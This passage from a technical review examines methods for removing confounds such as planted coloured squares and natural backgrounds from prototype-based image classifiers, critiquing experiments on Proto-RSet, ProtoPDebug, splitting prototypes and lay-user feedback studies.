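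Donnelly and colleagues say Proto-RSet guarantees that the corrected network meets the user's constraints and keeps its performance on the training set. The first guarantee is exact, since a removed prototype has a weight of zero. The second is weaker because it concerns training loss, which can stay low because the network still uses a confound, and because it depends on the Taylor approximation, which becomes less accurate further from w*.

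The approximation may be especially poor for a strong confound. When the square makes the network almost certain about every auklet, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the approximate loss is nearly flat around w*. Without the square, the network may become unsure about these images, and the true loss can then rise much faster than the curvature at w* suggests. Some last layers inside the ellipsoid could therefore have a true loss above the limit. Computing the true loss of a particular last layer shows whether it does.

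Donnelly and colleagues set the limit as a multiple of the best loss, which creates another difficulty. They allowed a loss of up to 1.1 times the best in most experiments, but 1.2 times in their study with lay users, who removed planted squares, because training loss is a less accurate guide to performance when the training data are confounded. The next table shows what these limits mean for two invented networks.

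| Best training loss | Rise allowed at 1.1 times | Rise allowed at 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A confound that predicts the labels well lowers the best loss, which makes the allowed rise in loss smaller. So the limit is tightest when the user needs the most room to remove something. A looser limit helps, but it also admits last layers that are worse. Donnelly and colleagues knew that the data were confounded when they chose 1.2, but someone looking for a natural confound wouldn't know how far to loosen the limit. Measuring the loss on images without the confound would be more reliable, but such images may not exist.

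A low loss also doesn't determine how a network reaches its answers. *Many Ways to be Right* (2025), which extends Rashomon sets to networks that use named concepts, reports that equally accurate networks can rely on different concepts. Proto-RSet uses this kind of variety to offer a choice of networks, but a person still has to decide which one relies on valid evidence.

### Requiring prototypes and adding new ones

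Users can also require Proto-RSet to give a prototype at least a certain weight. Among the last layers that meet this requirement, the program looks for the one with the lowest approximate loss. If that loss is above the limit, no last layer in the ellipsoid meets the requirement. The requirement cuts the ellipsoid with a half-space, and what remains is no longer an ellipsoid. The simple method for removing prototypes then stops working, so users have to finish removing prototypes before they set minimum weights.

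Requiring the network to use a good prototype doesn't remove a bad one. In the two-prototype example with h at 0.8, suppose the first prototype is on the square and the second on the plumage. If the user requires a plumage weight of at least 2, the loss rises by 0.18 and the square's weight falls from 2 to 1.2, so the network relies less on the square but still uses it.

Donnelly and colleagues tested this operation by requiring up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes in networks for birds, cars and dogs. Test accuracy stayed about the same, whereas raising the weights of the same prototypes reduced it sharply. This shows that many different last-layer weightings can give similar accuracy, but not what happens when the required prototypes compete with a confound.

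When too many constraints leave no acceptable last layer, Proto-RSet can add new prototypes. It picks a training image at random, then a random feature vector from that image's grid, and repeats this as often as needed. It then computes a new ellipsoid for the larger set of prototypes and reapplies all the user's earlier constraints. This is quick because the backbone doesn't have to change.

The new prototypes come from the same confounded images, and the procedure doesn't check what they show. Some may be on the background, as several were in the skin-lesion network, so the user has to inspect them too. They can also only show features that the backbone represents. If the backbone never learned to tell auklet plumage from albatross plumage, sampling more patches won't supply a good replacement for the square.

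### Splitting a prototype that mixes two things

Deletion is a crude remedy for a prototype that matches both a wing and some foliage, because it removes the wing as well. Michalski and colleagues developed a method called YoursProtoP that splits such a prototype in two. It works with PIP-Net and has three steps:

1. The program copies the prototype, including its last-layer weights.
2. A user, or an automatic procedure, sorts the prototype's patches into two groups, A and B. The program also collects a reference group of patches that strongly activate other prototypes.
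3. The program trains the original to respond to group A and the copy to respond to group B, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

For a patch in group A or B, the loss is −log(activation of the matching prototype). An activation of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and an activation of 0.9 gives 0.11. PIP-Net's softmax makes the two prototypes compete, so the loss doesn't need a separate term to push the other one down. For patches in the reference group, the loss penalises activations above about 0.1 for both prototypes, so that neither begins to respond to unrelated parts. Finally, the program gives the two prototypes new last-layer weights and trains those weights for one pass through the data.

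The automatic procedure saves users from checking hundreds of prototypes. It compares the feature vectors of each prototype's patches to find separate groups in which all the patches resemble one another. A prototype with at least two such groups, each containing two or more patches, is a candidate for splitting. The procedure ranks the candidates by how different their groups are.

Michalski and colleagues first tested splitting on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of 50 bird classes assembled from 26 parts. Because a computer draws the birds, the experimenters know exactly which parts each patch contains. They measured pattern purity, defined as 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts in a prototype's ten strongest patches. One prototype that mixed "red wing with leg" and "leg only" split cleanly into two prototypes, one for each pattern. Purity rose most over the first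 few splits, but accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

On CUB-200, they split the ten prototypes that the automatic procedure ranked highest. Purity, measured here as the share of a prototype's patches that contain its most common body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

They then recruited 54 people through the online platform Prolific, 18 for each of three datasets. Participants saw ten prototypes, decided whether each was inconsistent, sorted the patches of the inconsistent ones, and judged the results of the split.

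| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that participants called inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes that they called more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on how to sort patches | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between participants and the automatic procedure | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time in minutes and seconds | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

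The figures for birds and cars suggest that people can do this task quickly and mostly agree about it. For pets, Michalski and colleagues suspect that many of the prototypes mixed more than two things, so there was no obvious way to form two groups. YoursProtoP makes only two-way splits, although a user could split the results again.

The ratings of the finished splits are probably too favourable, because the interface told participants which set of patches came from their own sorting before asking whether it was more consistent than the original. A fairer test would have hidden which set was theirs or used different people as judges. The first row also doesn't estimate how common mixed prototypes are, because the program had picked the ten that looked most mixed.

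Splitting could help with a confound if the user then disables the unwanted half, removing the foliage prototype and keeping the wing prototype. Otherwise, splitting might make the model rely more on the foliage. A mixed prototype has one weight per class for both the wing and the foliage, but after a split each has its own. The foliage weight could then grow if foliage predicts the species better than the wing does in the training data. The experiments measured consistency and accuracy, neither of which shows whether this happens.

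### Editing a table of prototypes and concepts

Deleting and splitting assume that a user can tell from a few patches what a prototype stands for. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) attach written labels to the prototypes so that a user can check and correct each one. Their design builds on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "blond hair" and then use only those concepts to predict the class. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the user can't see what the network counts as blond hair, which may be something in the background.

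A Prototype-Grounded Concept Model classifies an image in four stages:

1. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts and blacks out everything around each one.
2. The network compares each part with its prototypes and gives every prototype a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one.
3. Each prototype has its own list of concepts, and the network combines these lists according to the probabilities. It then rounds each concept to present or absent.
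4. A final classifier predicts the class from the concepts alone.

The user can inspect all the prototypes in a table, where each row shows one prototype's picture and its concepts. The pictures in a concept's rows define that concept for the network. For example, if "red" appears in only two rows, the network detects red only in parts that resemble one of those two pictures.

The user corrects the network by editing the table. In an example from the slides of Colamonaco and colleagues, the picture in one row shows a big blue rubber cylinder, but the concepts include "red". The user can change "red" to "blue" or delete the row. The user can also add rows with new pictures. For a single image, the user can tell the network that a part doesn't resemble a certain prototype, or that it belongs with another prototype.

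The design also makes the displayed picture more trustworthy than in a ProtoPNet, where a prototype's vector can carry information that the displayed patch doesn't show. Here the network turns each prototype's vector into a picture, then encodes that picture as a new vector, which it uses for every comparison. The new vector can't include information that isn't in the picture. Halfway through training, the program replaces each generated picture with the closest real image part and keeps it fixed.

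These measures make it harder for a network to use a hidden confound, but they leave some gaps. The segmentation model can black out a blue square beside a bird, but a marker line across a lesion stays in the segmented part. The guarantee about pictures also doesn't hold for the bird photographs in CUB-200, because Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on feature vectors from an ordinary network instead of on the photographs. The prototypes there correspond to feature vectors, and the ordinary network may already have mixed the background into them.

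When a user deletes a row, other prototypes take over its role, much as they do when a prototype is removed in Proto-RSet. Suppose an image part has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three prototypes. If the user deletes the first, the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. Even a part that shows only a confound has to match something, unless the network has learned a prototype for empty parts, as it did in one dataset of simple objects.

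Colamonaco and colleagues tested the corrections on pairs of coloured handwritten digits. In the training and validation data, they relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s, so some rows had the wrong digit in their list of concepts. They measured concept accuracy on test images with correct labels.

| Correction | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting wrong rows | 92.9% | 96.9% |
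| Editing their concepts | 92.8% | 97.8% |

A model trained on correct labels reached 99.2%, so editing closed just over three-quarters of the gap and deletion just under two-thirds. Editing has an advantage here because a picture of a 3 is still useful once it has the right label.

Relabeling fixes these errors but not confounds. Anyone can see and correct a wrong label, because the picture shows a real 3 and only the word beside it is wrong. A confounded prototype shows a blue square or a patch of sea, even though its label can be right for every training image. Changing the label would not make the square valid evidence for an auklet, so the user would have to delete the row, and the network would need another prototype that can identify the bird.

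The method also requires more preparation than ProtoPNet. It needs concept labels for the training images, supplied by people or generated by another model, and a segmentation model that finds the right parts. On celebrity face photographs, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On CUB-200, the two models identified species about equally well, with accuracies of 63.4% and 63.6%. Both are well below the 76% to 80% that Chen and colleagues reported for single ProtoPNets, although the backbones and image preparation differed.

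## Experiments with planted confounds

An experimenter who plants a confound knows which images contain it and where. They can leave it out of the test images, or count how many prototypes respond to it. They can also train a second network on the same photographs without the confound, and compare the two networks' scores to see how much the confound lowered accuracy. In an invented example, a correction raises a network's score from 0.45 to 0.70. The correction has recovered almost all of the lost accuracy if the clean network scores 0.72, but just over half if it scores 0.90.

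The drawback is that planted confounds are usually easy to recognise. People can tell that a flat coloured square isn't part of a bird, and a method that works on squares may still fail on natural backgrounds.

### Coloured squares on three of five species

Bontempelli and colleagues built their test from the first five species in CUB-200: the black-footed, Laysan and sooty albatrosses, the groove-billed ani and the crested auklet. They put a square of fixed size at a random position on every training image of the black-footed albatross, the Laysan albatross and the auklet, with a different colour for each species. The training images of the other two species and all 132 test images had no squares. CUB-200 has only about 30 training photographs of each species, so they made 900 per species by randomly rotating, skewing and shearing the originals.

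ProtoPDebug, which pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches, received one such patch for each of the three colours of square. Its main competitor was IAIA-BL, which penalises prototypes that respond outside an expert's mask. Every network had a pretrained VGG-16 backbone and two prototypes per class.

| Network | Feedback | F1 score on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet trained without squares | None | The standard for comparison |
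| ProtoPNet trained with squares | None | Well below the clean network |
| IAIA-BL | 3 masks, one per colour of square | No better than the uncorrected network |
| IAIA-BL | Masks on 5%, 20% or 100% of training images | Better with more masks, but below the clean network even at 100% |
| ProtoPDebug | 3 forbidden patches | Level with the clean network |

The scores are averages over 15 runs according to the paper's text, or 17 according to a figure caption. Marking three patches worked better than using masks on every training image. The squares were at random positions, so this is good evidence that a mark on one image carries over to others.

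The comparison with masks is less reliable. Bontempelli and colleagues tried four weights for the mask loss (0.001, 0.01, 1 and 100) and kept the one with the best F1 score on the test images, averaged over three runs. Choosing a setting on the test images normally raises a method's score, so this should have helped IAIA-BL. But the best weight, 0.001, was also the smallest they tried, and an even smaller one might have done better. They also report that other weights gave inconsistent results, so the ranking could depend on the choice of weight.

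At a weight of 0.001, the mask loss is a weak penalty. Suppose a prototype matches a square exactly at one position of the 7 by 7 grid, with a similarity of 9.2, and responds nowhere else. If we ignore the smoothing, that position becomes a 32 by 32 pixel block in the enlarged activation map. The penalty for that image is 0.001 × 9.2 × 32, or about 0.3. The same match would add 368 to ProtoPDebug's loss. A weight of 1 would have made the two penalties similar in size, but IAIA-BL did not get its best test score at that weight.

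Full masks may also have failed because a mask only controls where a prototype responds, a problem that no weight would fix. Le and colleagues point out that the feature vector at one position also depends on pixels outside the patch it appears to represent, so a prototype could respond on the bird's wing, satisfy the mask, and still pick up the colour of a nearby square. Training might normally teach the backbone to separate the wing from the square, but the backbone was frozen in these experiments.

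All the methods received their feedback at the start of training, so ProtoPDebug prevented the network from learning the squares, but the experiment did not test whether it could correct a network that already relied on them. The experimenters also supplied the feedback themselves and knew what to forbid, whereas a user would first have to find the confound among the prototypes.

The test also covers only one of the two errors in the earlier auklet example, which is failing to recognise an auklet without a square. No test image has a square, so the test can't show whether one would still make the network call an albatross an auklet. The forgetting loss only lightly penalises a prototype that is moderately similar to a forbidden patch, so such a prototype could still respond to squares without lowering the test score.

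Bontempelli and colleagues noticed another problem, which is that ProtoPDebug occasionally chose water as a prototype, something nobody had forbidden. Its good test score doesn't rule out reliance on water, because the clean network was free only of the planted confound and could use water too. Four of the five species are seabirds, so water probably helps to distinguish them from the ani in both the training and the test photographs.

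### Planted backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset, which has artificial backgrounds, tests for both errors because it includes waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The forgetting loss worked well on coloured squares, but it made no difference to performance on the worst group when Enouen and Galhotra tried it on Waterbirds.

Besides the adapted loss and the trainable backbone, two other differences may have mattered. Their networks had already learned the backgrounds before the correction began, and a patch of bamboo or sea is less uniform than a square of one colour. The result doesn't show that patch marking fails in general, but its success on squares may not carry over to other confounds.

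CBDebug, the paper's own method, raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 79.4% by combining reweighted images with pasted background patches. Reweighting alone reached 74.2% and pasting alone reached 75.5%, both close to the 74.4% from removing the marked prototypes. The comparison didn't include a clean network, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining error comes from the backgrounds and how much from birds that are hard to classify anyway.

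### What deletion can leave behind

Bontempelli and colleagues also used the coloured squares to argue against simply deleting prototypes. When both prototypes of a class are on the square, as in their ordinary ProtoPNet, deleting them leaves the class with no prototypes to weight when the last layer is refitted.

Deletion works little better when a diversity term (weight 0.1) keeps the second prototype off the square. The second prototype had learned something irrelevant, so deleting the first would leave the model with almost nothing to identify the class by.

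This shows that deletion can fail, but not how often. The evidence consists of activation maps for individual prototypes. Bontempelli and colleagues predicted that the second prototype would classify poorly, but they did not report the accuracy after deletion. They also used only two prototypes per class. They found no benefit from using more, but a ProtoPNet with the usual ten has more chances of keeping a useful one.

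Enouen and Galhotra measured the effect of deletion in Post-hoc CBM, which describes each image with named concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", instead of prototypes. Users removed the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. In a separate run, the program also refitted the last layer after the removal. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Post-hoc CBM | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
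|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Marked concepts removed and last layer refitted | 33.2% | 84.4% |

In Post-hoc CBM, removal alone lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on both datasets, although results varied between users with standard deviations of about 15 points. In PIP-Net, the same kind of removal raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. Post-hoc CBM had learned roughly 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net had learned about 100 to 200 prototypes and so was more likely to have useful ones left after removal.

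Refitting restored accuracy, but partly by introducing new confounds. On Waterbirds, the refitted model gave weight to "water" and "bamboo", which are also background features. On MetaShift, it ended up almost exactly where it had started. A user who saw only that accuracy had recovered might wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

### Removing prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues tested deletion on a much larger scale, but without planting confounds. They trained 18 ProtoPNets, using six backbones each for photographs of birds, cars and dogs. They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each network, one after another. They compared Proto-RSet with disabling, hard removal, refitting with a penalty on the removed prototypes' weights, and ProtoPDebug. ProtoPDebug was so slow that they tested it at only a few removal counts.

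Proto-RSet kept or slightly improved test accuracy in all 18 networks. Disabling prototypes reduced accuracy substantially, probably because a class that loses a prototype scores lower against classes that have kept all of theirs. Donnelly and colleagues report in the paper's text that hard removal was the only other method that didn't lose accuracy, but in a figure caption they name refitting with a penalty instead.

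Only disabling, which just changes a few numbers, was faster than Proto-RSet. The methods that retrain took far longer, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

To check whether the removal had worked, Donnelly and colleagues summed the absolute values of the last-layer weights on all the "removed" prototypes. A total of zero means that none of them affects the class scores. The total stayed at about zero for Proto-RSet and for disabling, but under penalised refitting it rose as they removed more prototypes.

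That result probably understates the problem for confounds. A random prototype is often replaceable, so restoring it does little to lower the loss. But a prototype on a square that identifies every auklet in the training data can lower the loss a lot, so keeping its weight at zero would take a correspondingly larger penalty.

The accuracy results are much less informative about removing confounds. The bird networks had between 8 and 16 prototypes for each of 200 species, or 1,600 to 3,200 in total. Removing 100 at random takes an average of one prototype for every two species, so most species keep nearly all of theirs. To remove a confound, a user instead removes several related prototypes from the same class, often the ones with the most weight.

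Suppose a network has 2,000 prototypes, two of which match the auklet's blue square. The chance that 100 random removals include both is (100/2,000) × (99/1,999), or about 0.25%. In nearly every run, at least one of the two would remain, and it could take over the other's weight if the other were removed. Accuracy would drop little, partly because the network could keep using the confound.

The test photographs would not expose this, because they share any natural confounds with the training photographs. Stable accuracy shows that the network can do without 100 of its prototypes, but not whether the remaining ones use valid evidence.

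Random removal is also an unfair test of ProtoPDebug, because ProtoPDebug forbids a visual feature and not just one prototype. If the prototype chosen at random is a good one of an auklet's head, Proto-RSet can shift weight to another prototype of the same head. ProtoPDebug pushes all of the auklet's prototypes away from that patch, so the class may lose the head as evidence. One would then expect accuracy to drop, because the method is doing what the user asked. The same behaviour is an advantage for a blue square, which the user wants every prototype to avoid.

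A more informative test would remove the prototypes that match a planted confound, then count how many remaining prototypes still respond to it. Donnelly and colleagues counted these in a separate experiment, in which lay users edited a network trained on bird images with coloured patches.

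## Studies in which lay people gave the feedback

Two groups recruited lay people on Prolific to pick out a network's bad prototypes. The confounds were natural backgrounds in Bontempelli and colleagues' study and planted coloured patches in Donnelly and colleagues' study. Lay people also supplied the ratings for R3 and sorted patches for Michalski and colleagues, but neither study tested whether a network had stopped using a confound.

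### Finding species that the network knew by their backgrounds

Nobody knows in advance which species natural confounds affect. Bontempelli and colleagues identified the affected species by cutting the bird out of each CUB-200 test photograph and pasting it onto the background of another species. Where the bird originally in that background had covered more of the scene than the pasted one, they filled the gap with random pixels.

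They then trained one ProtoPNet on whole photographs and another on birds with the background removed, and tested both on the swapped pictures. If the first network did much worse than the second on a species, it had probably been recognising that species partly by its background. They kept the 20 species with the largest gaps in F1 score. Training on 20 species instead of 200 can change which prototypes a network learns, so they repeated the comparison on those 20 and chose the five with the largest gaps. These were the black-footed albatross, the yellow-bellied flycatcher, the green violetear, the seaside sparrow and the cliff swallow. The network still had to tell all 20 species apart, but users gave feedback only on these five.

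### Bird or background?

Each species had two prototypes, so there were ten to inspect. For each prototype, the program took the five training photographs that activated it most and highlighted the most activated 5% of pixels. If the highlight fell into separate pieces, the program dropped any piece smaller than 200 pixels and made each remaining piece its own question. Participants had to say whether the highlight covered some part of the bird or "exclusively (or very nearly so) the background".

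Ten new participants, all native English speakers, answered the questions in each round. A patch became forbidden if at least 80% of them called it background. They took six seconds per picture on average, and their agreement was 96%. At that speed, one person could have answered all the questions from the three rounds in about 25 minutes.

| Round | Patches shown | Background | Bird | No agreement |
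|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| Second | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| Third | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

The share of background patches fell from 20% to 8% and then to 4%. The procedure stopped after the third round with three background patches remaining, because a prototype passed if users found no confound in the photograph that activated it most. A prototype could therefore pass while still responding to the background in other photographs.

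The question was also lenient. Users would leave alone a highlight that covered half a wing and half the sky, because it covered some part of the bird. This probably helped users agree with each other, as did a bonus for participants whose answers matched other people's. A program could have answered the same question from the bird outlines that come with CUB-200. Still, the study shows that people can give this feedback quickly, which matters for datasets that have no outlines.

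### Better scores, mostly for two species

The table compares the original ProtoPNet with the network after two corrections. It gives the version of activation precision that weights pixels by their activation, with one value for each of the two prototypes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
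| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Average as reported | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The ten starting values for activation precision actually average 0.72, so the gain may be 0.18 and not the reported 0.22.

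The F1 scores matter more because they seem to come from the photographs with swapped backgrounds. Bontempelli and colleagues describe the swapped test images as part of this dataset, but they don't say outright that the final scores use them. If the scores do, the improvement is direct evidence that the network relied less on the background, because a network that still recognised flycatchers by the branches behind them would do badly when the background changed.

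Four fifths of the total gain in F1 came from the flycatcher and the violetear. The seaside sparrow's prototypes moved onto the bird, raising activation precision from 0.79 to 0.95, but its F1 score rose by only 0.01. The 20 species included two other sparrows, so telling the sparrows apart may have been harder than finding the bird. After correction, the two prototypes of each species had almost identical activation precision. Both may have activated on the same body part, since the ordinary losses don't keep them apart.

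It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback. The five species had the largest gaps, and the network may have done badly on some of them by chance, so their scores could have risen on retraining anyway. The corrected network also trained for longer than the original, and the paper doesn't report results for a network that had the extra training without the feedback. It also doesn't give the final scores of a network trained on birds without backgrounds, which would show how much room for improvement remained.

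### Why a new confound appeared

In the first round, prototypes matched branches for two species and the sky for a third. Most of these confounds disappeared after the first correction, but then a prototype for the albatross matched the sea. Users forbade that too, and every prototype passed in the third round.

The forgetting loss penalises the use of one feature, but it doesn't make the bird easier to recognise. A prototype that leaves a forbidden patch will move to whatever else reduces the training loss. For an albatross, that could well be the sea, which is in many albatross photographs but few flycatcher photographs. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are harder to learn or noisier.

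Other networks have this problem too. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and in the training images, both the background and an object beside the car match the label 95% of the time. They measured how far an ordinary network's accuracy dropped when only one of these cues was misleading.

| Training | Drop when the background misleads | Drop when the object misleads |
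|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Corrected for background only | 4.2 points | 26.9 points |
| Corrected for both | 10.9 points | 3.6 points |

The corrected networks used a method that focuses on the groups of images with the highest loss, and the researchers gave it labels for the backgrounds or objects in each image. Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the drop for misleading objects.

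A network may also have relied on the second confound all along, with the first one hiding it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this in a simple linear model, where each cue adds to the score if it agrees with the label and subtracts from it otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bird is worth 2 points, the background 1.5 and a watermark 2.5. The network is right if the total is above zero.

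| Photograph | Total at first | Total after the background stops counting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither confound misleads | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The worst total improves from −2 to −0.5. But the network now gets the third photograph wrong, because the weight on the watermark hasn't changed and the background had been compensating for it.

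Alavi found the same pattern with CUB-200 birds pasted onto land and water scenes, where some of the images had a watermark. Replacing the backgrounds in the training images raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Dealing with both confounds raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%.

For the albatross, the first explanation seems more likely, since the sea was new among its prototypes. Either way, an average score can rise while the network gets worse at some kinds of images. Further rounds of feedback help only if people can see each new confound. People can easily spot the sea, but they might miss something like the lighting of a scene.

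### Coloured patches on 100 species

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on a confound that anyone could recognise. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of the first 100 species in CUB-200, with a different colour for each species. Each square was a fifth of the photograph's width and height and was placed at random. Photographs of the other 100 species had no squares, and neither did any of the validation or test photographs.

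They trained many networks and chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, which they took as a sign that it had overfitted to the squares. They then checked by eye that some of its prototypes showed squares. They judged 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes to be clearly confounded. For each of these, the displayed patch and its three closest matches in the training images were entirely on squares.

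The researchers told participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colour patch, and to work quickly. Participants could earn a $10 bonus for correcting all the errors within 30 minutes, and four did. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20 who had either found no more than two of the 27 colour-patch prototypes or removed more than two prototypes from images without a square.

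The remaining 31 participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 44.6. Even someone who found all 27 would have had to remove about 54 others to reach that average. Some of the extra prototypes were probably partly on a square, and the strict definition excluded those. But the rules also allowed careless removals. Every training photograph of the first 100 species contained a square, so a participant could remove a good prototype of a wing from one of those photographs without being rejected.

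The researchers then used each participant's list of removals in three other methods: ProtoPDebug, disabling the listed prototypes, and refitting the last layer with a penalty on those prototypes' weights.

| Correction | Computing time in minutes | Change in validation accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Refitting with a penalty | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
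| Disabling | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |

Proto-RSet used about one forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time, although Proto-RSet's total includes an update after each change and ProtoPDebug's covers a single pass. The difference is smaller when people's time is included. Sessions with Proto-RSet took 33.6 minutes on average, of which participants spent about 31 looking at prototypes. Adding those 31 minutes to ProtoPDebug's computing time gives about 125 minutes, nearly four times as long as a Proto-RSet session.

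Proto-RSet's effect on accuracy was far more consistent than ProtoPDebug's, but refitting gave almost the same result as Proto-RSet. Proto-RSet's advantages over refitting are therefore its speed and its guarantee that removed prototypes have zero weight.

### Checking one participant's corrections

To see what remained after correction, Donnelly and colleagues randomly picked one participant who had found all 27 clearly confounded prototypes. They applied that person's feedback with both methods and looked through every prototype in the two resulting networks. This time they counted a prototype as confounded if most of its displayed patch was on a coloured square.

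| Network | Confounded prototypes left | Share of all its prototypes | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 7 | 0.5% | About 1,400 |
| ProtoPDebug | 21 | 6.3% | About 330 |

ProtoPDebug left three times as many confounded prototypes as Proto-RSet, but the share of its prototypes that were confounded was about thirteen times as high. The two ratios differ because the ProtoPDebug network ended up with far fewer prototypes, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. It averaged fewer than two per species, compared with about seven in the Proto-RSet network.

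Going by the count, the remaining prototypes can belong to at most seven species in one network and 21 in the other. The share is a better measure of how much of the network's evidence is confounded, since one confounded prototype matters more in a species that has only two prototypes. Neither figure accounts for last-layer weights, and Proto-RSet may have shifted weight from the removed prototypes to a confounded one that the participant missed.

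The participant hadn't marked the seven prototypes in the Proto-RSet network, and marking them would have removed them. ProtoPDebug does not guarantee removal, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It had one round of feedback, whereas the users in the natural-background study needed two corrections. Donnelly and colleagues also kept the loss weight of 100 from the experiment with five species, which makes the penalty for each forbidden match a fortieth as large with 200 species.

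The check covers only one participant, who had found all 27 items on the researchers' list. The study also accepted people who had found as few as three, and their networks probably kept many more confounded prototypes.

### Recognising a confound and discovering one

In both studies, the researchers told people what to look for, so participants didn't have to work out that branches or coloured squares were a problem, or decide whether an unfamiliar feature was valid evidence. The results are good evidence that lay people can recognise an obvious confound once someone has described it, but provide little evidence about whether they would discover one themselves.

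The researchers also filtered the feedback. Bontempelli and colleagues used only patches on which at least eight out of ten people agreed, which anyone who can recruit ten people could also do. Donnelly and colleagues excluded 39% of their participants by comparing their feedback with a list of known confounds. Nobody has such a list for a natural confound, so an organisation using this method would have to accept some feedback that Donnelly and colleagues would have rejected, or find another way to check it.

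### Why accuracy hardly changed

Proto-RSet changed validation accuracy by only half a point. Most predictions should stay the same even if the correction works perfectly, because the validation photographs had no orange squares. A prototype on an orange square has no good match in them, so it adds little to the class scores before the correction and nothing afterwards.

Accuracy could still rise if the correction gave more weight to useful prototypes, but the effect would be small here. If each of the 27 clearly confounded prototypes belonged to a different species, and removing it raised accuracy on that species by ten points, average accuracy over the 200 species would rise by only 1.35 points. Removing good prototypes by mistake could easily cancel this gain.

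The loss of 6.4 points from disabling the prototypes suggests that they were of some use on photographs without squares. Some of them probably showed parts of birds. Disabling them may also have put their species at a disadvantage, as in the random removals.

A failed correction could also leave accuracy unchanged, because if another prototype still responded to the orange square, it too would match nothing in the validation photographs.

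### Pasting the patch onto the wrong bird

A better test would be to paste the coloured square that the network learned to associate with an auklet onto a validation photograph of an albatross, and see whether the prediction changes to auklet. A grey square would be the control, since any square can hide part of the bird or otherwise disrupt the prediction. The next table gives invented results for three networks.

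| | Uncorrected | Successful correction | Failed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs without squares | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Albatrosses called auklets, no square | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Albatrosses called auklets, grey square | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Albatrosses called auklets, auklet's square | 40% | 1% | 25% |

Only the last row separates the successful correction from the failed one.

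Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ordinary image classifiers. They had noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet carried a watermark, so they put a similar watermark on every validation picture. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, and its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, similarly inserted into skin images the coloured calibration charts that a classifier might be using as a shortcut.

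Donnelly and colleagues took the 100 colours in order from a continuous colour scale, so species next to each other in the list have nearly identical squares. A network that still relies on colour might predict a neighbouring species, so the experimenter in the bird experiment should count those errors as well. The experimenter should also record how much the auklet's score rises, not just whether the prediction changes. In an experiment with eight redundant shortcuts, Alavi found that changing one of them rarely changed the prediction, because the others outweighed it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on scores revealed all eight.

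The test wouldn't require new participants. The researchers already have the list of prototypes each person removed, which they used to produce the corrected networks, so they could run the test on all 31 participants' corrections and all four methods.

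## Mammography

It takes a radiologist to judge whether a patch of tissue is valid evidence about a breast lesion, whereas anyone can see that a coloured square isn't part of a bird. In the IAIA-BL study, Barnett and colleagues supplied the radiologist's judgement as masks on 30 training images.

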